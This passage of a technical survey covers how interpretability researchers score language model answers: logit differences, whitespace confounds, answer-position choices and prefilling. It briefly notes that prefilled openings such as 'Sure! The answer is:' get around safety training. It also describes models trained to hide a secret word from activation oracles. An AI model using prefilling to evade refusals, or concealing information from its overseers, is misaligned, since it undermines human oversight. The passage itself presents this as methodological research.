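They suggest calculating several measures in every experiment, because this takes little compute compared with running the model, and agreement between measures is stronger evidence than any one result. Accuracy is a poor measure for finding components that might matter, because it ignores partial effects. It is reasonable for testing a finished explanation, when the question is whether the model still gets the answer right. KL divergence suits studies of the model's whole output, but it penalizes deviations in either direction, including many unrelated to the task.

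Comparing several measures would also expose some of the spelling problems. If the probability of " Paris" falls sharply while its logit difference to " Rome" stays the same, a researcher has good reason to check the top tokens before concluding that the model has lost the fact.

### Why early studies used single-token answers

The target-based measures above don't cover words that the tokenizer splits, such as "Colosseum". Early studies avoided the problem by choosing words that the tokenizer keeps whole. The sentences about John and Mary contain only single-token names, and a study of Python documentation filled its prompts with random single-token English words. For the task of completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", researchers kept only years that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into two pairs of digits. Zhang and Nanda limited the numbers in their addition problems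 to 250 because the tokenizer might split larger ones.

The prompts had to match, as did the answers. The two prompts in each pair about landmarks have the same number of tokens because patching aligns prompts position by position, and replacing a three-token subject with a four-token one would shift everything after it.

Such datasets let researchers study a mechanism without also handling tokenization, but they leave out rarer names, longer numbers and many words in other languages. A model may handle a name that it outputs over several tokens differently from one that it outputs as a single token. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) observed that almost all work in the field still used tasks with single-token outputs. Some newer studies score whole answers instead. For example, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) does this for numbers that models read from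 bar charts.

### Averages over many targets

Other studies treat every token in ordinary text as a target in turn, rather than hand-picking answers, and report average accuracy. The targets then depend on the tokenizer and the text. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an average can look like convincing evidence for one thing when it reflects another.

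They looked at a common way of asking which layers of a model do which job. A researcher disturbs either the early or the late layers, measures how much accuracy drops on two collections of text, and compares the drops. Li and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, and Wikitext, which consists of Wikipedia articles. They define damage as accuracy without the disturbance minus accuracy with it, and combine four damage values into one number:

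interaction = (early damage on maths − early damage on Wikipedia) − (late damage on maths − late damage on Wikipedia)

Suppose disturbing the early layers causes a drop of 10 percentage points on mathematics and 6 on Wikipedia, while disturbing the late layers causes drops of 5 and 4. The interaction is (10 − 6) − (5 − 4) = 3 points, or +0.03. A reader might naturally take a positive value to mean that early layers are especially important for mathematics.

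Li and colleagues disturb the model mildly, replacing each output h in the first or last third of the layers with 0.8h + 0.2g, where g is the average output of the same layer at the same position over all texts in the collection. They score the model less conventionally, by comparing its usual next-token prediction with the token three positions ahead. For example, some tokenizers split "The answer is 9" into "The", " answer", " is", a lone space and "9". After "The", a prediction of " answer" is right about the next token but counts as wrong, because the target is the space.

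Li and colleagues first calculated the interaction for all targets together, which they call the pooled estimate. They then calculated it separately for whitespace, numbers, punctuation, function words (such as "the") and content words. Only tokens made entirely of spaces, tabs or line breaks count as whitespace, so a word with a leading space counts as a word.

| Targets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
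|---|---|---|---|
| All (pooled) | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Content words only | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| All types except whitespace, weighted | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| All types, weighted as in Wikitext | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

The pooled estimate is positive in all three models, and in two more that Li and colleagues checked, but only whitespace has a positive interaction. The estimates for the four other types are negative in every model, and the pooled estimate becomes negative when whitespace is excluded. A researcher who saw only the pooled estimates could easily mistake them for a replicated finding about mathematical reasoning.

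Whitespace makes up 8.1% of the GSM8K targets and 2.5% of the Wikitext targets with Qwen's tokenizer. Applying the GSM8K proportions to both collections gives a contribution of 0.081 × 0.518 = +0.042 from whitespace and −0.021 from everything else. The total of +0.021 is close to the pooled estimate, even though the combined contribution of the other types, which make up more than nine tenths of the targets, is negative. With the Wikitext proportions, the result is negative for Qwen and Llama. It remains slightly positive for Gemma because the effect on whitespace is large enough to outweigh the other types even at a share of 2.7%.

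### Why disturbing the late layers produced spaces

The positive result came from an apparent improvement when Li and colleagues disturbed the late layers, not from damage to the early ones. Without any disturbance, the models correctly predicted about 2% of the whitespace targets in GSM8K, which is unsurprising for tokens three positions ahead. When they blended the late layers towards their average, accuracy rose to between 79% and 95%.

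A single space became the models' top prediction at 70% to 91% of all positions in GSM8K, almost regardless of the actual target, so they got most of the spaces right without becoming better at finding them. Blending towards the average seems to pull the late layers towards a default continuation that is common in the dataset. In GSM8K this is a space, the most common target three positions ahead. In Wikitext it is a comma or " and", so accuracy on whitespace there changed by at most 16 points.

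The formula subtracts late damage on mathematics, and an improvement counts as negative damage, so a large late improvement on mathematics adds a large positive amount to the interaction. For whitespace in Qwen, the late layers contribute +0.62 and the early layers −0.10, for a total of +0.52.

The effect did not depend on where in a solution the spaces occurred, and it was not limited to the phrase "The answer is". It also held under a deliberately bad classification that counted every token with a leading space as whitespace. The estimate shrank by a factor of more than eight, but whitespace still had the largest positive value in every model.

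Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a target margin, the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit among all others. Estimates for whitespace were again positive, at 1.2 to 3.4 logits, and those for content words three positions ahead were negative. With log probability, however, the pooled estimate was −1.03 for Qwen, +0.14 for Llama and +0.25 for Gemma, so a researcher using that measure would have found no consistent effect across models to explain.

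A smaller effect appeared with ordinary next-token targets and a different disturbance, which blends each text's activations with those of another text from the same collection. Content words had a positive interaction of 0.009 to 0.015 in five models. However, accuracy can fall only where the model was right to begin with, and targets of the same type can be more predictable in one collection than in another. Qwen2.5-7B predicted 88% of the content words in GSM8K but 39% of those in Wikitext. When Li and colleagues separated the targets that each model had predicted correctly from the others and gave both collections the same proportions of each, the estimates shrank to between −0.003 and +0.003, and none was distinguishable from zero.

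### Checking the targets before running a model

Some of this risk can be detected with the tokenizer alone. Li and colleagues propose a screen that compares two collections by their share of whitespace targets and their average number of characters per token. Mathematics has shorter tokens than prose, mostly because of its numbers and symbols.

| Risk | Difference in whitespace share | | Difference in characters per token |
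|---|---|---|---|
| High | At least 0.045 | and | At least 0.50 |
| Low | At most 0.020 either way | and | At most 0.35 either way |
| Medium | At least 0.030 | or | At least 0.35 |

A high rating also requires a minimum difference in the overall mix of target types. Some pairs meet none of these conditions and stay unrated. Source code is a special case because most of its whitespace is line breaks and indentation, which have a function in the program.

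Among pairs with high or medium risk, 14 combinations of pair and model had a positive pooled estimate, and all 14 became negative without whitespace. Among the remaining pairs, this happened in 2 of 10. Li and colleagues also rated several new pairs before running any model on them, and all 15 results they scored fell in the range predicted from the rating. This is encouraging but not a strict test, because they had used earlier results to choose the range boundaries, and they call the evaluation exploratory.

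For studies that average over natural text, they recommend the following:

1. Report the proportions of target types and the characters per token for each collection.
2. Save the identity of every target token together with whether the model predicted it.
3. Report the effect for each type of target, without whitespace, and with the same proportions for both collections.
4. If a positive effect remains for some type, check whether it persists after separating targets that the undisturbed model predicts from those it does not.

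Apart from the first step, this reuses predictions that the experiment has already produced, so it needs no further model runs.

The main result applies only to one kind of disturbance, targets three positions ahead, and top-1 accuracy. With the other disturbance, the interaction for whitespace three positions ahead was close to zero. The models have 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the release includes no code or result files that others could use to repeat the analysis. Li and colleagues also built their own example. They took two pairs of datasets from work on DoLa, a method that compares predictions from different layers to make a model more factual, but they did not test DoLa's results. It is therefore unknown how many published claims about layers depend on a mix of targets in this way. Li and colleagues consider experiments like the one with the Eiffel Tower less exposed to this problem,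 because the researcher fixes the target token when writing the prompt.

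## Where the answer begins

A language model computes a distribution over next tokens at every position, so a prediction target must specify a position as well as a token. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", the obvious position is the last token of the prompt. The choice is harder for multiple-choice questions, even though the answer is a single letter. Their prompts commonly end in "Answer:", and researchers compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. They have to decide whether the space after the colon belongs to the prompt or to the answer, and a chat model may begin its reply with something other than the answer letter.

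### The space after the colon

Llama 3.1's tokenizer allows both choices. In the table, ␣ stands for a space.

| Choice | End of the prompt | Target for answer D | Token number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space in the prompt | Answer + : + ␣ | D | 35 |
| Space in the answer | Answer + : | ␣D | 423 |

The two sequences spell the same string, but only the second is its canonical tokenization. When "Answer: D" occurs in training text, the tokenizer merges the space with the letter, so a lone space token followed by "D" almost never appears in the training data. Lone space tokens do appear before digits, because this tokenizer keeps digits separate from a preceding space. Ending a prompt with a bare space is therefore normal before a number but unusual before a letter.

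*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) calls this the prompt boundary problem. In its example, the prompt "Hello wor" becomes the tokens "Hello" and " wor". A user would expect "ld" next, but "Hello world" is tokenized differently, so training does little to make the model predict "ld" there. The problem also occurs without stray spaces, and *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found it to be common in ordinary use of languages that don't reliably separate words with spaces. Some methods condition correctly on such prompts by considering other tokenizations, but most multiple-choice evaluations just put the space at the end of the prompt or the start of the answer.

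According to *SuperBPE* (2025), chat models avoid the problem of a token spanning the prompt and the answer, because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. This separation is enough only if the reply starts empty. If a researcher starts the reply with "Answer:", an ordinary token could span the new boundary after the colon.

### Fifteen models with the space on either side

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much the choice matters. They found that practice varies, and that even Hugging Face's evaluation library, Lighteval, treats the space differently from one dataset to another. They tested 15 open-weight models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters on six benchmarks, the largest of which, MMLU, has 14,042 questions from 57 fields. For each question, they normalized the logits of the answer letters into probabilities that add up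 to 1 and took the most probable letter as the model's answer.

On MMLU, every model was more accurate with the space in the answer token. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 2.46 percentage points, with a median of 0.74, and 13 of the 15 were statistically significant. These are five of the models:

| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | Calibration error, "D" | Calibration error, " D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
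| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |

The top-ranked of the 15 models changes from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B when the answer letter's token includes the preceding space. The largest difference on any benchmark was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text reports it on HellaSwag, but the full results show a gap of exactly this size on TruthfulQA (63.3% to 75.0%).

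Calibration error measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model gives its answers an average probability of 80% but only 70% of them are right, the gap is 10 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. The error was lower for 12 of the 15 models when the answer token included the space, and significantly lower for 10 of them.

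They recommend putting the space in the answer token. One argument for the bare letter is that it is the same token as the label in the list of options, where "D" starts a line. To test this, they put a space before every label in the list, so that " D" matched instead. If matching mattered much, the advantage of " D" should have grown, but for Llama 3.1 8B it shrank from 2.46 to 1.36 points. For this model, the advantage also persisted with five worked examples in the prompt, with shuffled options and in five other languages, but it was no longer significant when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

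With the labels 1 to 4, accuracy was 62.21% either way, because Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits " 1" into a space and "1", so both choices produce the same tokens. This fits the explanation that unfamiliar token pairs cause the difference, but it also means that the recommendation doesn't apply to numbers. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a prompt that ends in "Coherence:" and expects one of five ratings. Adding a space to each rating raised the total probability of the ratings' first tokens in Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.99. However, all five ratings then began with the same space token, so the first token could not distinguish them. When a tokenizer separates the space from the number, the space belongs in the prompt.

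### Replies that begin with something else

Chat models often begin a reply with a phrase, as in "Sure, the answer is C". At the first position of this reply, the model is predicting "Sure", and normalizing over the four letters hides that. Suppose A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0002, so the model almost certainly won't write a letter there. Dividing by their sum gives 40%, 10%, 30% and 20%, the same scores they would get if the probabilities were 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model were certain to write one of the letters.

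Two studies compared the highest-ranked letter at the first position with the answer in the generated text. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six chat models on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues. A trained classifier identified the option chosen in each survey reply, with 99% accuracy on test data. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added Gemma 7B. On MMLU, the instruction was to reply with only a single letter, but the highest-ranked letter and the answer in the text still often disagreed.

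| Chat model | Different answers | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% or 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The two papers give different text accuracies for Llama 2 7B. On the survey questions, the disagreement reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B, partly because the model often refused to give an opinion. Showing an example of the answer format increased the disagreement for most models. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C for about 85% of the survey questions with Llama 2 70B, while the text answers were spread more evenly.

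Part of the problem was that the answer often came after the first token. Llama 2 always began its reply with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". *Look at the Text* therefore also read the second token of Llama 2's replies and the third of Gemma's. This made the results slightly more robust to changes in the question, but still less robust than the text answers.

### Newer models

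Newer models follow instructions better, but later results suggest that they can still have this problem, depending on the model and the prompt. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most probable first token in the whole vocabulary was a valid label. On MMLU, it was valid for 85.9% of questions with Qwen-2-7B, but only 10.7% with Phi-4-14B and 9.5% with Llama-3.1-8B. Even a valid label may not be the model's answer, since "A" may be the first word of "A possible answer could be C".

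Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Reading the generated answer gave 77.2% or 75.2%, depending on the version, and comparing letter probabilities after a plain-text prompt gave 75.8%. Comparing letter probabilities at the first position of a chat reply gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between this first-position method and generated answers was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* and found a median gap of 2.8 points across eight models, but a maximum of 40.9. Researchers therefore can't assume that the first position works for a new model because it worked for the last one.

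On open-ended tasks, the first token may contain almost no information about the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B assigns an average probability of 0.995 to its most likely opening token on school mathematics problems. Forcing the model to start with a different token barely changed how often it solved the problems.

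Guo and colleagues propose measuring option mass, the sum of the probabilities of the options' distinct first tokens before normalization, because normalization hides it. In the example with "Sure", it would be 0.001. Their main prompt contains a short note about a passage and a quoted multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. The model must then estimate how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, choosing from five numbers ranging from 10 to 90. Qwen3-4B tended to answer the quoted question first, writing "A" and then "50" in one case. The median option mass of the five numbers at the first position was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

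After normalization, these numbers still looked like a forecast. Guo and colleagues tested the forecast by calculating its AUC, the probability that a case with a correct reader receives a higher forecast than a case with an incorrect reader. The AUC averaged 0.49 across three Qwen3 models, where 0.5 is chance.

A score can still be useful when option mass is low. In a different test, models judged whether a proposed answer was true. In the three Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most about 10⁻⁷, yet comparing the two separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on a trivia benchmark. Logit differences also ignore every token outside the comparison, so a logit difference between two tokens that the model is unlikely to write next may be informative or meaningless. Only comparing it with the behaviour of interest can show which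 it is.

### Fixing the opening words

The simplest remedy is to write the start of the model's reply, which researchers call prefilling. Cappelletti and colleagues began the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: " and read the next token. The share of valid labels on MMLU rose from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4-14B. The opening's trailing space may partly explain these uneven results. When scoring was restricted to the labels, average accuracy over 14 benchmarks rose by 1.8 to 25.9 points, depending on the model.

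In the forecasting task, prefilling the answer with "Out of 100 such readers, about " raised the median option mass above one half in all nine models that Guo and colleagues tested with this prompt. The average AUC for the three Qwen3 models rose to 0.62, but the forecasts were still weak, with a larger squared error than always answering 50%. Deleting the quoted instruction also brought the option mass close to 1 in these models, but the average AUC over four models was 0.05 lower than with the prefilled opening. High option mass therefore shows that the model is about to write one of the options, but it doesn't show that the model's choice is a good measure of anything.

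Prefilling is very useful for interpretability studies because it puts the answer at a known position and needs only one run per prompt. Activation patching can then compare the same position across prompts, if the rest of the prompt also aligns. However, the activations at this position depend on words the model might not have written. Prefilling began as a way to get around safety training, because an opening such as "Sure! The answer is:" can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In a study of survey answers, it could make the model choose a lettered option instead of refusing. Prefilling also removes any reasoning before the answer. In *Mind the Gap*, such reasoning had raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 63.93% to 70.11%. A circuit found after a prefilled opening explains how the model answers immediately, which may differ from how it normally answers.

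Prefilling can also fail outright. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to choose a number and found that Mistral-7B-Instruct gave any valid number a probability below 0.0001 after a prefilled opening. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the option mass, the most probable token and whether the options have distinct first tokens, and repeating these checks whenever the opening changes.

### Finding the answer in the generated text

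Another option is to let the model write its reply and then find the answer in it. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) did this to study whether hidden states reveal errors. An external algorithm extracted the short answer from a long reply, and a search found the tokens that spell it. The study then examined hidden states at up to four positions: just before the answer, at its first and last tokens, and just after it. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) used GPT-4o to find the answer tokens and reported an accuracy of 96.62%.

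This keeps the model's own wording, but it requires generating every reply and usually running a second model. Both studies discard cases where no answer was successfully extracted, which may exclude refusals and vague replies, so the remaining sample can differ from the original. The answer may be the third token of a reply, or it may follow a paragraph of reasoning that has already stated it, in which case the hidden state before the answer reflects copying as much as recall. Because the answer's position varies between replies, patching position by position no longer compares equivalent points.

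Always using the last token would restore a fixed rule, but that position may not be meaningful. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes studies that look for the truth of "Boston is in the US." only at the full stop. Looking only there assumes that the model carries the relevant information forward from where the claim is made.

### Scoring the text itself

Researchers who need only the answer can ignore positions and read the text. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, lets models reason freely but requires the final letter inside a tag. This works for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available, although it also tests whether a model follows the format. Measured accuracy also depends on the rule for extracting answers. Verma applied three rules to the same 1,319 replies to mathematics problems and got accuracies of 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%.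 The rule that gave the lowest score sometimes picked up intermediate results.

Generated text, like top-1 accuracy, misses partial effects, which is its main drawback for interpretability. Probabilities at a fixed position would show these effects, but they can also suggest a change in behaviour that never occurs. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied questions on which models preferred an outdated answer to a newer one. Adding a date to the prompt made the newer answer score higher than the outdated one in 61% to 81% of cases across four models, but the models gave the newer answer in only 1% to 15% of cases when they wrote freely. With a steering method called TAS, the newer answer scored higher in 32% to 54% of cases and appeared in free writing in 0% to 18%.

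A patching study that measures logits at a fixed position can also generate replies to some of its prompts, with and without the patch, to check whether a change in the logits changes what the model writes.

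## Adding probability over spacing and capitalization variants

Even after a researcher has settled where the answer begins, a model may divide its probability between several spellings of that answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the colour of a marble, and the distribution at the answer position contains these entries:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| " red" | 0.30 |
| "Red" | 0.10 |
| " blue" | 0.35 |
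| "Blue" | 0.02 |

The remaining 0.23 is spread over many other tokens, none with more than 0.01. A researcher who compares " red" with " blue" will conclude that the model prefers blue. Adding up the probabilities of each word's spellings gives 0.40 for red and 0.37 for blue, which reverses the conclusion.

### The probability of a set of tokens

A variant set S contains the tokens that a researcher accepts as spellings of one answer. Its probability is the sum over its members:

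P(S) = Σ p(v), for all v in S

The next token can be only one vocabulary entry, so " red" and "Red" are mutually exclusive. Summing the probabilities of the accepted spellings therefore gives exactly the probability that the next token is one of them.

Adding the probabilities of spacing and capitalization variants works only within the distribution at a single token position. A reply can begin with "Red" and contain " red" a few tokens later, so adding probabilities from two positions would count some replies twice and could give a total above 1. The sum also leaves out any spelling that the tokenizer splits into multiple tokens.

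The log-odds are log(0.30/0.35) = −0.15 for the two spaced tokens and log(0.40/0.37) = +0.08 for the sums. Both values are close to zero and could reasonably be read as no clear preference. But in many patching experiments researchers look for a change of sign, and here the sign depends on which spellings are included.

### A logit for the whole set

Logit differences have advantages over probabilities, and they extend to sets. Dividing the exponentials of the members' logits by the usual softmax denominator gives

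P(S) = Σ_{v∈S} exp(zᵥ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

This has the same form as the probability of a single token if the numerator is written as exp(z_S), where

z_S = log Σ_{v∈S} exp(zᵥ)

The function on the right is the log-sum-exp, and z_S is the set logit. As with single tokens, the softmax denominator cancels in log P(S) − log P(S′), so this difference equals z_S − z_S′ and doesn't depend on tokens outside the two sets.

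In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, " Paris" and "Paris" had logits of 5 and 2, and " Rome" and "Rome" had logits of 1 and −2. The set logits are 5.05 for Paris and 1.05 for Rome, a difference of 4. This difference stays at 4 if Paris alone or both cities lose the leading space, and becomes −4 if the answer changes to Rome. The ordinary logit difference between " Paris" and " Rome" fell from 4 to 1 when only Paris lost its space.

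A set logit on its own is as arbitrary as a single logit, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. This can be a problem for attribution methods whose contributions must add up to the chosen number. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that GPT-2's raw logits for target tokens are around −100, so the contributions mostly account for an offset that has no effect on the output. The paper subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, or uses a logit difference where there is a natural alternative answer. Either correction also works for a set logit.

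### Why contributions no longer add up

Many methods split a logit into contributions from the model's components. For a single token, the split is exact if the rescaling before the unembedding stays fixed, because the logit is the dot product zᵥ = wᵥ · h and the components' outputs add up to h. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) uses the same dot product to analyze contributions to a token's logit.

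The set logit is a curved function of h, so a method needs its gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change:

∇z_S = Σ_{v∈S} αᵥ wᵥ, where αᵥ = p(v) / P(S)

This is an average of the spellings' unembedding vectors, weighted by each spelling's share of the set's probability. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25 for red, and 0.95 and 0.05 for blue.

The weights change whenever the balance between spellings changes. Suppose head A adds 1 to the logit of " red" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "Red", while head B does the opposite, so together they have no effect. The gradient estimates their separate effects on the set logit as +0.5 and −0.5, which correctly sum to zero. But if a researcher adds each head's output separately to the original state, the set logit changes by +0.76 for head A and −0.05 for head B, which sum to +0.71 instead of zero.

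Multiplying the gradient by each component's vector and adding the results has a different problem. The total is Σ αᵥzᵥ, the weighted mean of the members' logits, and this is lower than the set logit by

−Σ_{v∈S} αᵥ log αᵥ

This is the entropy of the weights. It is zero if one spelling has all the probability, and at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 for two spellings. In the marble example it is 0.56 for red and 0.21 for blue. The set-logit difference is +0.08, but the contributions add up to −0.27, so the researcher would be explaining a preference for blue when the summed probabilities favour red.

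Activation patching avoids the second problem because it reruns the model and calculates P(S) from the new logits. The effects of separate patches may still not add up, but the method measures each one correctly.

Another option is integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path between two states instead of relying on a single point. *IG-Lens* (2026) uses them to divide the change in a token's probability among layers, and in its example the contributions sum to within about 0.0001 of the total change. Because P(S) is a sum of probabilities, the contributions calculated for " red" and "Red" can be added. The values depend on which layers the researcher includes.

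After fixing the set of token variants, a researcher still has to choose whether to explain a logit, a log probability or a probability. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the tokens of a prompt by their influence on one output token, once for each of these quantities. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log probability and probability.

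The last figure is surprising because, at any one point, the gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by a positive number, which can't change a ranking. The difference probably arises where a method combines gradients or effects from several points. Whatever the cause, two studies that use the same variant set can still give different results about which parts of a prompt matter.

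### Alternatives to the sum

Researchers also combine variants in other ways. Applied to the marble example, these rules give different winners:

| Rule | Red | Blue | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.37 | Red |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.35 | Blue |
| Mean logit, shown as a geometric mean of probabilities | 0.17 | 0.08 | Red |
| Sum within the top 2 tokens | 0.30 | 0.35 | Blue |
| Sum within the top 3 tokens | 0.40 | 0.35 | Red |
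| Sum, renormalized over the two answers | 0.52 | 0.48 | Red |

The maximum uses only the most probable spelling. That spelling is a single token, so the contributions to its logit add up exactly. But the maximum can change when probability moves between spellings. If " red" fell from 0.30 to 0.20 and "Red" rose from 0.10 to 0.20, the sum would stay at 0.40 while the maximum dropped by a third.

The sum of the spellings' probabilities is at least their maximum and at most the maximum times the number of spellings. With four spellings per answer, the sum and the maximum can therefore rank two answers differently only if the answers' most probable spellings differ by less than a factor of four, or 1.39 logits. The probability of a fixed token can fall below the maximum by any factor. For example, directly after an opening quotation mark, " Paris" may have a thousandth of the probability of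 "Paris".

A mean logit is linear in the hidden state, so contributions add up exactly here too. But it gives every spelling the same weight, however unlikely, which makes it a poor measure of how likely the model is to give the answer. Adding "RED" with a probability of 0.0001 would barely change the sum for red, but it would lower the geometric mean from 0.17 to 0.014. Raising "RED" from 0.0001 to 0.01 would then affect the mean logit as much as raising " red" from 0.003 to 0.30.

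A top-K filter adds the probabilities of only those spellings that are among the K most probable tokens. This is convenient if a commercial service returns probabilities for only a few tokens. But if K is 10, a spelling that falls from rank 10 to rank 11 drops out of the sum, even if its probability hardly changed, so a small intervention can change the sum abruptly.

Renormalization divides each sum by the total for all candidate answers. This leaves the log-odds between candidates unchanged but hides their original total probability, which option mass was designed to measure.

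### Four forms of a colour

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) added probability over spacing and capitalization variants when testing whether a model's probabilities match the numbers in a prompt. If someone draws a marble from a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, a calibrated model should give "red" a probability of about 50.2%. GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

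For each colour, they added the probabilities of four forms, with and without a capital and with and without a leading space. The sum matters more here than in a study that only ranks the answers, because they compare the probability itself with a correct value. A model that gave 0.25 to " red", 0.25 to "Red" and 0.50 to " blue" would be almost perfectly calibrated, but would look biased towards blue if only the spaced tokens counted. The four forms also suit both kinds of model in the study, since a base model can continue the sentence with " red", while a chat model may begin its reply with "Red".

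Lovering and colleagues call the approach "admittedly imperfect" because a sentence can continue grammatically in many other ways. They therefore checked the total probability of all the options before interpreting the split between them. They argue that a total of 0.30 leaves it unclear whether the model has understood the task, but that the split becomes meaningful when the total is above 0.75.

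On the colour problems, totals ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 for the eight base models and from 0.54 to 1.00 for their chat versions. On word problems, such as whether lightning struck a spruce or a cedar, one GPT model had a total of only 0.46. Adding probability over capitalization and spacing variants evidently doesn't capture everything a model might write, and in some models the missing probability is too large for spelling to plausibly explain.

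### Labels in a table classifier

In *TABSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) combined the sum with a top-K filter and renormalization. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to classify table rows, for example using fields such as "age:50 workclass:private" to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their method removes combinations of fields from the prompt and measures how much the distribution over the classes changes.

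One method assigns each class a set of tokens and adds the probabilities of those among the ten most probable. The stated reason is that importance scores based on a single token are unstable. The sets may also include fragments such as "ye" from a split "yes", which raises the question of how to count them.

The top-10 filter could cause problems because the method evaluates up to 800 combinations of fields per row, and a label may enter or leave the top ten as fields disappear. Chaudhary and colleagues compare distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which limits these problems because it remains finite when a class has zero probability, while KL divergence can become infinite.

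Adding probability over variants doesn't prevent renormalization from hiding a drop in the labels' total probability. If removing a field made both "Yes" and "No" a hundred times less probable, the field would appear to have no influence, even though the model would almost never answer the question without it. This may be rare in a model trained to output one of two labels, but the totals before normalization would show whether it happens. The paper's ablation experiments vary the distance measure but keep the rule for combining tokens fixed, so they don't show how much the rule contributes to the results.

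### The better of two forms

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide a secret word (book, flag, leaf, moon or wave), then asked oracles what the word was. Oracles trained on a model with a particular secret were worse than other oracles at reporting that secret.

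The oracle usually replies with a sentence that ends in the guessed word in quotation marks. Bersia and Gaintseva read the probability of the correct word at the position after the opening quotation mark, both with and without a leading space, and use the larger value because the natural form depends on the text before it. They also report the better of the two ranks. All five words are single tokens in both forms.

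Taking the maximum leaves out some probability, but that can't explain the main comparisons. With clues about "leaf", the maximum averaged 0.63 for the ordinary oracle and 0.28 for the oracle trained on the model hiding that word. The sum of both forms is at most twice the maximum, so the second oracle's sum would average at most 0.56, still below 0.63. This calculation omits capitalized forms, but they seem unlikely in a reply that copies a lower-case word into quotation marks.

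When a reply doesn't follow the usual pattern, the procedure searches the first 50 generated tokens for the position where the word's variants have the highest combined probability. This biases the result towards finding that an oracle reports the word, rather than fails to, because the highest of 50 values will exceed a typical one.

### A strict target with a tolerant test

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* searches for small groups of neurons and attention heads that a model needs for one fact in one kind of task, such as naming the capital of France in reply to an open question. The search uses only the probability of the correct answer's first token, without adding probability over variants. The study tolerates differences in spaces, capitals and prefixes later, when it tests whether removing a group makes the model fail.

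A search with a strict target could find components whose removal merely changes "Paris" to " Paris", since that also lowers the target's probability. A tolerant test afterwards would still mark the answer correct, so such components would not be counted as evidence about the fact. In one set of results for OLMo-2-7B, removing a group of components reduced accuracy on its own fact and task by 29% to 89% on the tolerant test.

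The test also generates three tokens and accepts the answer if it appears among them, for instance in "Hmm, Paris". For multiple-choice questions, it accepts "3" instead of "3)". These rules allow for more harmless changes than any sum of probabilities at one position could, but they give only a right-or-wrong result, so they don't show how close the model came to a different answer.

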